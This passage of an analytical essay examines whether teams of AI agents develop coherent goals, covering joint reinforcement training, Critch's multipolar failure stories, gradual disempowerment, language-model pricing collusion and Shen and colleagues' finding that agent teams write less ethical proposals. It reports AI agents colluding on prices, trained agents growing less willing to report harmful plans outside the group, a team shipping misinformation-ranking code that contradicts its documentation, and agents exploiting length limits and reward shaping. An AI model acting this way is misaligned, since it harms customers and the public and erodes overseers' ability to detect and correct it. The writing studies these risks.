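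This remains speculative. Nobody knows how to read a utility function out of today's language models, or whether they have one that is separate from the rest of the network. Dai replied that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and that AIs with separable goals would outcompete those without. But this reply assumes that separating the goals reduces capability only slightly, which nobody has shown.

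Dai's other mechanism, described in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), does not require utility functions. Dai notes that human companies stop growing at some size because coordination costs rise faster than the number of staff. Many of those costs come from differences in values, because managers have to monitor employees and people withhold information that would hurt them. Copies of one AI with the same values could ask one another for the truth, so a company run by them could keep growing well past the size at which a human company would stop.

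Shah pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to Drexler's services, because each service is optimized for its own task and their interests could conflict. Dai saw this as another reason to expect competition to replace services with a unified system. Shah found that reasonable, but still thought services were easier to build. Drawing on experience in large companies, Shah added that they struggled less because values conflicted than because the plan was too large and complex for an employee to understand, a problem copies would also face. Dai also admitted that many intellectuals had once predicted on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets, and called that a cautionary tale about such predictions.

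### One reward for a whole team

The components don't have to agree to a merger, because developers can produce much the same effect by training them together. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above average. *NeuroMAS* (2026) describes the simplest extension to a team, in which every component receives the same final score but adjusts only its own parameters. In a common form of the method, the adjustment to component i is proportional to

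(R − b) × ∇ log πᵢ(yᵢ)

Here R is the team's score and b is the average score on that task. The last term, the only one that differs between components, is the direction in which to change the component's parameters to make its own output, yᵢ, more likely.

Suppose the shop's owner trains all three components on total profit. The price setter's old metric ignored the advertising bill, so a round of the kettle routine would have raised its score. Now the price setter and the advertisement buyer each receive −$100. If an ordinary week scores 0, training makes both less likely to repeat their part in the routine, although neither has information about what the other did.

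The components may still not represent total profit as a goal. The price setter might learn only to leave prices alone when visits suddenly jump. Training on one reward therefore pushes a composite toward a coherent system-level goal, but the system may not represent that goal. This is enough to support the critics' claim about coherence, but not the classic argument about danger, which requires a planner.

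A single shared reward also becomes a worse training signal as teams grow, because each component's score depends on random variation in how all the others perform. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared a shared reward with an estimate of each agent's own contribution. In one role, the estimate had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three and 9% as much in a team of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on their own contribution did better than those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Better methods of assigning credit would remove this obstacle to integration, because an agent credited only for what it adds to the team's result still has that result as its target.

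### What developers have trained

The best-documented commercial system, the "agent swarm" that the Chinese company Moonshot described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), avoids joint training. An orchestrator learns by reinforcement when to create sub-agents and what to assign them, while the sub-agents stay fixed and are treated as part of its environment. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach trains. Moonshot said it chose this design because training everything together is unstable and because a correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did its job well.

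In broad searches, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times sooner than a single agent and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. But the orchestrator tended to fall back on doing all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. To counter this, the company added a temporary reward for creating sub-agents. It also had to reward finished subtasks, because the orchestrator could otherwise collect the first reward by creating sub-agents with no meaningful work to do. The orchestrator did better once it had learned to delegate, which suggests that serial collapse occurs because delegation is hard to learn rather than because training favors a single agent.

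Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), reports that Kimi K2.6 could direct 300 sub-agents, up from 100 in the previous version. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products that run agents in parallel, but Zhang found no public statement on whether either company trains its agents to coordinate. In August, *E³-Orch* (2026) again trained only the orchestrator.

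Other researchers now train the sub-agents as well. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) criticizes Moonshot's design because the main agent and the sub-agents can't adapt to each other. The paper trains one shared model for both roles, scores the main agent on the final answer, and has a judge assess each sub-agent's report. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) also trains one model for all roles. Its searchers learn from a stronger fixed model, while the leader and the answer-writer learn from the final result. In both systems, the sub-agents learn partly from signals about their own work.

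Zarov and colleagues went furthest, giving every agent in the organization the same credit for the collective result. They trained the model in 147 environments, with episodes lasting more than five hours. A chief executive agent decided whom to hire, and every agent could read a shared message board. During training, team leaders rose from about 1% to 11% of hires in software-building tasks, and the share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. The final model scored higher as an organization of nine agents than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Putting two other models into the same organization lowered their scores on 12 of 16. This is good evidence that joint training, not just the arrangement of roles, taught the agents to work together.

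However, joint training doesn't integrate every kind of team. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models in three arrangements and gave every role the same reward. When several models worked in parallel and another combined their answers, the team did no better than models trained alone and then placed in the same roles. The exception was a pair in which an evaluator could send an answer back for revision, provided that each role had its own trainable parameters. With models of 1.7 billion parameters, this pair's score on mathematics problems rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a model trained alone.

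The pair had learned a joint strategy in which the evaluator sent back answers that had run out of space and the generator finished them on the next turn. Neither half of this strategy is much use without the other, so this is real integration. But the strategy was also a way around a length limit, and allowing the single model a longer answer closed most of the gap between it and the pair at the larger sizes. Components can be closely integrated and still have learned only how to succeed under the rules of their training.

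### Copies of one model

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo expected strong incentives to copy a capable AI many times and to let the copies share what they learn. Many current teams of agents are built this way, which gives them a common starting point that Drexler's services would have lacked. If training leaves a bias in the model, every agent has it. This weakens Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance that copies with different wrong goals would struggle to cooperate, because a single reward adjusts the parameters that all the copies share.

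Copies of a language model can share dispositions and still have different goals, because a model's behavior depends on both its parameters and its context, which includes its instructions, its role and the messages it has received. The three copies that disabled one another's accounts in Anthropic's experiment had identical parameters but conflicting instructions. Dai's argument depends on copies having the same goals, which is true of today's models only if their instructions also agree.

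### Shared task goals and lasting goals

The organizations that Zarov and colleagues trained pursue a common goal for hours, which makes them more coherent than the skeptics' picture of separate services suggests. But each organization exists only for its task. It stops when the chief executive agent gives a final answer, the environment ends the task or time runs out, and nothing that happens afterward affects the reward. This kind of training therefore rewards agents for cooperating on whatever task they are given, but not for carrying a goal from one task to another.

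In separate tests of collective action, Zarov and colleagues found that the training did not improve cooperation uniformly and that the results depended on incentives and enforcement. If the agents had acquired a general goal of helping the group, we would expect a more consistent improvement.

Some changes did carry over to new situations. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts, and none seized control from humans or joined a cyberattack. But in two of three scenarios, they became less likely to report such plans to people outside the organization as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because training never rewarded outside reporting, though they did not test that explanation. A tendency to keep information inside the group could make any harmful goal harder to detect, even if the group has no lasting goal of its own.

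How far into the future a shared goal extends depends partly on the period over which developers score the team. A team that the shop's owner trains on one day's profit earns no extra reward by running the next day. If the owner trains it on a year's profit, behavior that keeps the team running until December earns more reward, so training will favor that behavior.

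## The case that harm does not need a coherent goal

A third group argues that a composite can do serious and lasting harm even if no component has a harmful goal and no single goal governs the whole. This group rejects an assumption shared by skeptics and critics, who disagree about whether composites will become coherent but agree that coherence is what would make them dangerous. If the third group is right, evidence that a system is incoherent isn't evidence that it is safe.

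Wei Dai raised an early version of this worry in the discussion of Ngo's objections. Dai expected harmful services to arrive before protective ones, because many harmful services only have to solve narrow technical problems, while many protective ones seem to need broad, general reasoning. Designing poisons, for example, requires chemistry, but helping a government respond to them also requires medicine, law and politics. Dai concluded that a world of services would be "quite unsafe, and hard to make safe", while a unified agent, though highly unsafe by default, might become safe with enough research. Dai's argument reverses the skeptics' ranking without assuming that the services share any goal.

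Dai admitted that the order in which services arrive is very hard to predict. The argument has also weakened since 2019, because developers now tend to build teams of agents on general models. They no longer have to wait for broad reasoning before building protective services, though a lack of funding may still delay these services.

### Processes that don't depend on particular agents

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch makes a more general argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also "agent-agnostic" because different people lead at different times. Thomas Krendl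 Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains that roles and market structure predict the outcome of such a process better than facts about particular firms.

In Critch's main story, competing software companies sell an assistant that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers let it run their teams, firms without it fall behind, and the automated firms start trading mostly with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show any harm. By the time people realize that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. Production then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need but machines don't.

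Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up with the firms. The ending stays the same because competition works as a control loop, correcting departures from a path. If the owner of the household-goods shop insists on approving every price while rival shops let their software decide, the owner will either give up the approvals or lose customers to those rivals. Either way, humans approve fewer of the prices in the market. The trend persists even though no component represents it as a goal. Critch advises against calling such a process an agent, because the label would confuse more than it helps.

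Another of Critch's stories involves hardly any persistence by the AI systems. Two countries each connect a system that detects attacks to one that retaliates automatically, and one detector malfunctions. The resulting war kills everyone, although neither country wanted it and none of the systems had a long-range plan.

Commenters on the post objected that the AI systems in the main story seem misaligned in the ordinary sense, since an AI that served its firm's shareholders could compete as hard as any rival and still give them the proceeds. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might let its automated chief executive skip consultations because rival boards have done so, even though every board would prefer that all of them slowed down. Each decision then fits the board's wishes slightly less well, and the errors multiply, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million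 times is practically zero.

The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Critch's main story requires both small misalignments in many systems and a failure by their owners to strike a bargain. The commenters also doubted that looking after people would cost a firm enough to put it out of business. Critch agreed that the cost is tiny in the long run, but thought that firms that didn't pay it could win early on. The story depends on that early advantage, which nobody has measured.

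### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

People currently keep these institutions roughly in line with their interests in two ways. They exert explicit influence through voting, boycotts and strikes. They also have implicit influence, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important, because institutions need human work and cooperation. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy's output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can neglect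 its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

In the shop example, this could happen without any change in an AI system's goals. The shop caters to people because they have wages to spend. If AI takes over most paid work and automated firms do most of the buying, the same price setter with the same metric will serve those firms instead. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its own local goal.

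Kulveit and colleagues expect misalignment in one institution to spread to others rather than be corrected by them. For example, the state could tax automated firms and support the people who lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The firms could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

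The argument identifies real incentives, but it is a forecast that depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role and on governments failing to redistribute power as well as income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption in such scenarios, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. A serious economic or political crisis could slow that progress and give people time to react.

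### High prices without an agreement

Researchers can test a smaller case with pricing software. Sellers in an ordinary cartel agree to keep prices high, but Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran simulated markets in which four firms each let a language model set a price for 200 rounds. The models couldn't communicate. Their instructions told them to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination or competitors' strategies. With competitive prices, each firm would earn 0.08 per round. If all four charged what a monopolist would, each would earn 0.20. Lee measured how far a market had moved from the first figure to the second:

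collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the firms' profits average 0.17, the index is 0.09/0.12 = 0.75. Prices near the monopoly level are hard to sustain, because a firm that undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for that round. Even so, markets where Claude Haiku 4.5 ran every firm reached an index of 0.79. The index was 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.24 for DeepSeek's model. Firms run by GPT-5 nano earned no more than they would have under competition, but only because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

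These were cheap models in an artificial market, but there is some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

No seller chose the market-wide pattern that harms customers, but the sellers themselves may be quite coherent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which could see their rivals' past prices sometimes turned down a profitable price cut because they expected rivals to respond with cuts of their own. This is planning in service of a represented goal. The pricing experiments therefore show that harm doesn't need a *unified* goal, but they don't show that it can arise without any coherent goal.

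### Teams of well-behaved models

Rival sellers have opposed interests, so it may not be surprising that they fail to look after the public. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic and again including Sohl-Dickstein, studied cooperative teams in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared a single model with a team of its copies, each with its own role, on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics.

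Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs modeled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In one, a bank wants to increase its lending profits by 25%, and notes that its most profitable customers are often poor households and members of minorities who pay late fees and keep refinancing. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single model received a list of the same roles and simulated the discussion.

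A panel of seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for its business value and once for its ethics. The business grade included savings and how soon the client would see results. The ethics grade followed Claude's constitution, the published principles on which Anthropic trains its models, and covered eight areas, including discrimination, privacy and personal security. A proposal with a low ethics grade therefore departs from Anthropic's own standard, but it might still pass other tests of ethics.

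The other two tasks were software projects, in which a project manager split the work among programmers who approved one another's code. One team built a system to recommend 50 news articles. The researchers gave false articles more views on average, so a system that optimized only for views would recommend misinformation. The other team wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers didn't need judges for these projects because they could run the finished programs, measure views and costs, and count false articles and missed cases.

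With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams on average did better at business and worse at ethics than single agents. On the consulting jobs, the teams scored 2.92 points lower on the seven-point ethics scale. About a fifth of this gap came from refusals, which get nearly perfect ethics grades and which single agents produced more often. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations. On a job about expanding a social media app, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53 on ethics, compared with 3.41 for the teams.

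AI judges might reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The researchers told the raters to consider what would happen if a company carried out the proposal and to give no credit for careful language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI judges for the same proposals. People also scored single agents higher, but by a smaller gap, which suggests that the AI judges overstated the difference. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

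### How the constraints disappeared

Shen and colleagues identified two causes from the transcripts. The first is that dividing a task narrows what each agent considers. In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their part. A single agent saw the whole problem and always reasoned about its ethics.

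One run of the news project shows how far this can go. The single agent ranked articles by a formula that penalized misinformation:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

In the team, one agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimize misinformation. Another wrote the ranking code:

score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

If a false article has a misinformation score of 0.9, an accurate one has a score of 0.1, and both have an engagement of 1 and a confidence of 0.8, the single agent's formula gives the false article 0.37 and the accurate one 0.93. The team's formula gives them 0.87 and 0.31, so it ranks the false article first. In the actual run, 88% of the team's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The mismatch with the documentation looks more like a mistake that nobody caught than a goal of spreading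 falsehoods, though an observer might ascribe that goal to the team.

The second cause is that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the others. In the consulting teams, colleagues ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them, so the objections often did little to change the final proposal. In another run of the news project, a programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague did, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may make agents less careful, since each can assume that ethics is someone else's responsibility.

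The result for the bank combined both problems. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and offered an alternative, which scored 7 for ethics but only 2 for business. The team's proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. It targeted areas where household incomes were below $45,000, and the team responded to the ethical concerns by planning documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

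These teams had a common goal, because every agent was working for the same client. Each subtask served that goal, while the ethical limits often dropped out because no subtask included them. This is strong evidence against the idea that dividing a task among well-behaved models makes the result safer. It is weaker evidence that harm can occur without any coherent goal, since the teams pursued profit coherently enough to improve their business scores.

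### How general the result is

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested more specifically for safety as an agent. A smaller gap between teams and single agents could mean that the new model behaved better in teams, or only that it was more cautious everywhere. To tell these apart, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

score = b₀ + b₁ × team + b₂ × newer + b₃ × (team × newer)

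"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The baseline b₀ is the older model's score as a single agent, which the researchers let vary between consulting jobs. The gap is b₁ for the older model and b₁ + b₃ for the newer one, while b₂ is the newer model's improvement when it works alone. Ethics scores run from 0 to 1, and the gaps were as follows.

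| Task | Team minus single agent, Opus 4.1 | Team minus single agent, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis policy | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks, where the teams also lost most of their business advantage. On news recommendations, the gap didn't shrink at all. Single agents and teams both improved by 0.213, so a team running the newer model scored 0.071 higher than a single agent running the older one. That team was safer than a team running the older model, but still less safe than the newer model working alone. A few Opus 4.5 teams also wrote very unethical proposals on two consulting jobs, which the small average gap doesn't show.

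Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps, but the GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its teams did worse at business than its single agents. Claude's constitution may be an unfair standard for OpenAI's models, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published rules and again found differences in only some scenarios.

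A team's structure mattered less than which model it used. Across 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, the gap didn't depend strongly on whether the team had a hierarchy or who could email whom. But all five models date from 2025, and the researchers chose the tasks to make profit and ethics conflict. So the study shows that good behavior in a single model doesn't guarantee good behavior in a team, but not how often ordinary teams in late 2026 do harm.

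### Whether such harm can be corrected

A skeptic can accept all of this and still think distributed goals are safer, because the harm is limited and people can fix it. Someone who found the faulty ranking formula could correct one line of code, and nothing in the team would hide the error or undo the fix. A unified agent that wanted to spread misinformation and foresaw the correction would have a reason to do both.

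The experiments support this reply. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient sellers settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor. With five patient sellers, it was 3%. Bichler and colleagues lowered prices by hiding rivals' prices from the agents and giving them summaries instead of full histories. For cooperative teams, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) traces the problem to agents that keep to their own roles, so that no agent takes on safety goals for the whole system. Its results suggest that teams can behave like aligned single agents if their members know those goals and have the authority to pursue them.

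Some obvious remedies do not work. Three patient sellers charged a markup of 36%, more than two did, and pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices. Lee found that mixing models from different companies did not by itself reduce collusion. Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review failed to close the gap in their teams. Any remedy also requires somebody to notice the problem first, and a manager who read only the news team's documentation would have thought the system was fighting misinformation.

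The ease of correcting a system also doesn't limit the harm it does beforehand. A hospital can rewrite its sepsis policy in an afternoon, but that doesn't help a patient who was already sent home under the old one. In Critch's story of the accidental war, the war leaves no survivors to repair the detector.

The deeper disagreement is about who would resist correction. The skeptics assume that the AI system would, as in the classic argument. In the scenarios of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues, resistance comes from people and institutions that profit from the system or can't afford to give it up. Kulveit and colleagues expect safeguards to reduce economic value somewhat, and the larger the loss, the stronger the incentive to evade them. The shop's owner can switch off the price setter at any time, but may go out of business if rivals keep theirs running.

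The skeptics' reply is convincing for a single product or team, because whoever can correct the system usually has a reason to. It is much less convincing for an entire economy, where correction requires many competitors to give something up at once. No experiment has tested harm on that scale, so the claim that such harm would be irreversible rests on arguments about incentives and on historical comparisons.

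## Whether a composite can hold judgments and goals that its parts do not

In its documentation, the news team in Shen and colleagues' experiment promised to minimize misinformation, but its code promoted it. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in courts, committees and companies, where people who each hold consistent views can reach contradictory judgments as a group. Procedures that prevent such contradictions can commit the group to a judgment that most members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit infer from this that some groups are agents with beliefs and goals of their own. If they are right and AI composites can be such groups, a composite could become coherent without any component holding its goals.

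### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a software company lets three models decide whether to release an update. Its rule is to release the update if and only if it has been through all its tests and the tests cover the main risk, that customers lose data. Each model answers three questions, and the majority settles each one.

| | Fully tested? | Tests cover the main risk? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
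| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model follows the company's rule, but the majority votes break it by accepting both conditions and refusing the release. A and B accept the first condition, while A and C accept the second, so only A accepts both and votes for the release.

Legal scholars first noticed in courts that a group's majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes from them an example in which three judges decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because any group that reasons from shared premises can face it. The group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting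 itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

The problem can also arise when the questions come up at different times. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defense, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. The party may end up with a budget that doesn't add up even if every member's own budget does. An AI composite that works for weeks is exposed to this version of the problem because it settles many questions one at a time, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

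A group's numerical estimates can also contradict each other when each member's estimates are consistent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's third figure is the product of the first two. The average estimates are €103,000 per worker and 30 million workers, which multiply to €3,090 billion, but the average estimate of total output is about €3,016 billion. The medians are inconsistent too, since the first two multiply to €2,756 billion and the median estimate of total output is €2,900 billion. So averaging several attempts, which made o4-mini's answers to single questions more consistent, can introduce contradictions when the questions are linked.

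### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that other procedures besides majority voting have this problem. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns the yes-or-no judgments of two or more members into group judgments, when the questions include whether each of two independent claims is true and whether both are. In the example, "release" amounts to the claim that both conditions hold.

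The theorem puts three conditions on the procedure. *Universal domain* requires it to work for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same if any two members swap all their answers. *Systematicity* requires the group's answer to a question to depend only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

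Rational judgments must be complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if, for every claim at issue, they include either the claim or its denial. They are consistent if they never include both. They are deductively closed if they include every claim at issue that follows from the others they include. The theorem is that no procedure that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can always give the group rational judgments.

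The table above shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on the number of votes for it. Three claims have exactly two votes each: that the update is fully tested, that the tests cover the main risk, and that the company should not release it. The group must therefore accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, the first two imply that the company should release the update, which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, it has rejected "do not release", so completeness requires it to accept "release". But "release" implies that the update is fully tested, which the group has rejected.

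Larger groups with an odd number of members have the same problem. Each added pair of members, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both, contributes one vote for and one vote against each of the three claims. In a group with an even number of members, "release" and "do not release" can tie, and a procedure that considers only the number of votes must then accept both or neither.

The theorem does not show that contradictions are common. Majority voting always gives rational judgments if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who answer yes are on one side and those who answer no are on the other. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so the group is as consistent as that member. The three models cannot be lined up this way. C alone doubts the testing, B alone doubts the coverage, and A alone favors release,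 so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

### Ways out of the dilemma

A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the theorem's requirements. The same three models can produce different decisions under different procedures.

| Procedure | Fully tested? | Tests cover the main risk? | Release? | Requirement given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on every question | yes | yes | no | deductive closure |
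| Majority on the two conditions only | yes | yes | yes | systematicity |
| Fixed order: release, testing, coverage | yes | no | no | systematicity |
| Model B decides | yes | no | no | anonymity |
| Unanimity | undecided | undecided | undecided | completeness |

*Premise voting* counts votes only on the two conditions and derives the decision from the results. Here it releases an update that two of the three models would have held back. It can also produce a decision that every voter opposes. In one of Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for safety equipment. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but every condition passes by two votes to one and the group approves it. If three models voted this way, a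 developer testing each one alone would see it refuse to release the update, but the composite would release it.

Premise voting can also make a group less cautious than most of its members when any one problem is reason enough to stop. Suppose the company halts an update if it finds either a security flaw or a privacy flaw. Model A finds only a security flaw, model B finds only a privacy flaw, and model C finds neither. Models A and B would each vote to halt, but the vote on each flaw fails two to one, so the update goes ahead.

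Alternatively, the group can decide questions in a fixed order and let the earlier answers limit the later ones, but then whoever sets the order can determine the outcome. If the models vote on the two conditions first, the company releases the update. If they vote on the release first and on testing second, the answers are no and yes. The group must then conclude that the tests miss the main risk, although two of the three models would vote that the tests cover it.

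Giving one member the final decision makes the group exactly as consistent as that member. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which this member decides only when the group's judgments contradict each other.

Requiring a larger majority also prevents contradictions, if the group can tolerate leaving questions open. With k questions, more than (k − 1)/k of the members must agree. For three questions, this is more than two thirds, so all members of a panel of three must agree. The models aren't unanimous on any question, so the company would leave all three undecided.

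### From consistent judgments to group agents

Pettit argues that any group with a purpose comes under pressure to keep its judgments consistent. To act on the purpose, it has to judge what opportunities it has and which means are best. These judgments accumulate, and eventually they imply an answer to a new question. If the group ignores them and simply votes on that question, its actions may work against one another, and members and outsiders will stop taking it seriously. The group will therefore try to "collectivize reason", holding itself as a whole to the standards of consistency that apply to a person. It will usually do this by something like premise voting, because a group that revised its past commitments whenever they became inconvenient would have no credibility either.

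Pettit defines an agent as a system whose beliefs and goals fit together, change in response to evidence and lead to suitable actions. A group that collectivizes reason can meet this standard, at least on matters that concern its purpose. But its judgments then can't always match its members' judgments, as the employees' vote shows. The same is true of its intentions. After the vote, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, although no member intends it at that moment. Pettit concludes that the group is an agent distinct from its members.

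The members' judgments and the procedure they accept determine the group's judgments, so this does not require a mysterious group mind. Pettit calls these agents "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". They don't perceive anything themselves, and they form views only on matters related to their purpose.

A *group agent* in this sense has a system-level goal and also corrects conflicts between its decisions. The household-goods shop has such a goal, to lock in printer customers, but nothing in the shop compares the price of kettles with the money spent on advertising them, so the contradiction continues. A group agent would notice it and change one of the two decisions. If a composite could do this, the critics would be right that composites can become coherent even if no component holds a goal for the whole.

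According to Pettit, group agents are "made, not born". The theorem helps explain why, since consistent members don't automatically produce a consistent group. Someone has to set up a procedure for noticing and resolving contradictions. In one version, the members take a provisional vote and get feedback on how the group's judgments fit together. If the judgments clash, the members list the possible revisions and vote on which to make. The three models, for example, could vote on whether to change the group's answer about testing, coverage or release.

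The philosopher Townsend doubts whether Pettit can explain group agency without making it mysterious or redundant, and asks who makes group agents. In practice, the maker of an AI composite is usually a developer, or an owner who connects the parts.

### Doubts about group agents

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts the mathematics but draws a different conclusion. The results imply that the group intentions people ordinarily talk about can't all be both rational and determined by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. List and Pettit give up the fixed rule, whereas Flanagan gives up rationality. Flanagan argues that a group, unlike a person, has no first-person knowledge of its intentions to report, so others must work them out from whatever determines them, usually the rule. For instance, when a court's majority judgments conflict,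 the judges don't vote again on which one to revise.

An AI composite does not escape this argument just because its orchestrator can write "our goal is to reduce misinformation". That statement is one component's output, and the news team's documentation shows that such statements can be wrong. Records of how the composite reached its decisions are better evidence. If Flanagan is right, a composite can have goals and still be incoherent, so showing that it has a goal of its own would not settle the dispute between the skeptics and the critics.

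Another objection is that members may not vote honestly. Moen (2019) argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that premise voting gives members a reason to misreport their views on questions they care less about. Suppose that in the release example, model B cares only about stopping the release. B believes the update is fully tested but votes no on that question as well. Testing now fails by two votes to one, so the company holds the update back and records that testing is incomplete, although two of its three models believe otherwise. This mistake makes sense given what B wanted, but someone who treated the panel as a single rational agent could not explain it. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents reliably predicts their behavior only under ideal circumstances.

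This is a serious objection to List and Pettit's theory, because they argue for group agents partly on the grounds that treating a group as an agent explains its behavior better than looking at its members does. The objection matters less for composites whose components have no reason to misreport.

Real organizations also rarely satisfy the theorem's conditions. In many companies, the directors have more say than the other members. List and Pettit acknowledge that directors often have the authority to keep a company's judgments consistent unless shareholders revolt, and Pettit admits that equal voting is unrealistic for most groups. He replies that members can endorse a decision without voting on it if they could leave or object and choose not to. That may preserve the idea of membership, but it weakens the case for a separate group agent. As Moen notes, a group ruled by one member isn't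 an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are that member's. As a few officers gain authority, a separate group agent becomes less necessary to explain the organization's judgments.

### Which AI designs supply the feedback

Dietrich and List note that the aggregation problem also arises when a system combines the inputs of several AI agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most teams of language models reach decisions by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus. These methods differ in how much feedback the composite gets about whether its judgments are consistent.

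Majority voting can settle an isolated question without contradiction, but it doesn't ensure consistency across questions because nothing in the procedure compares each answer with earlier ones. If a release requires only adequate tests and coverage, a panel could approve both in separate votes and still reject the release, without any component detecting the contradiction.

In a debate, models see one another's arguments and can revise their answers. This may make their answers similar enough for majority voting to give consistent results, but agreement can reduce accuracy. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) found that models often gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

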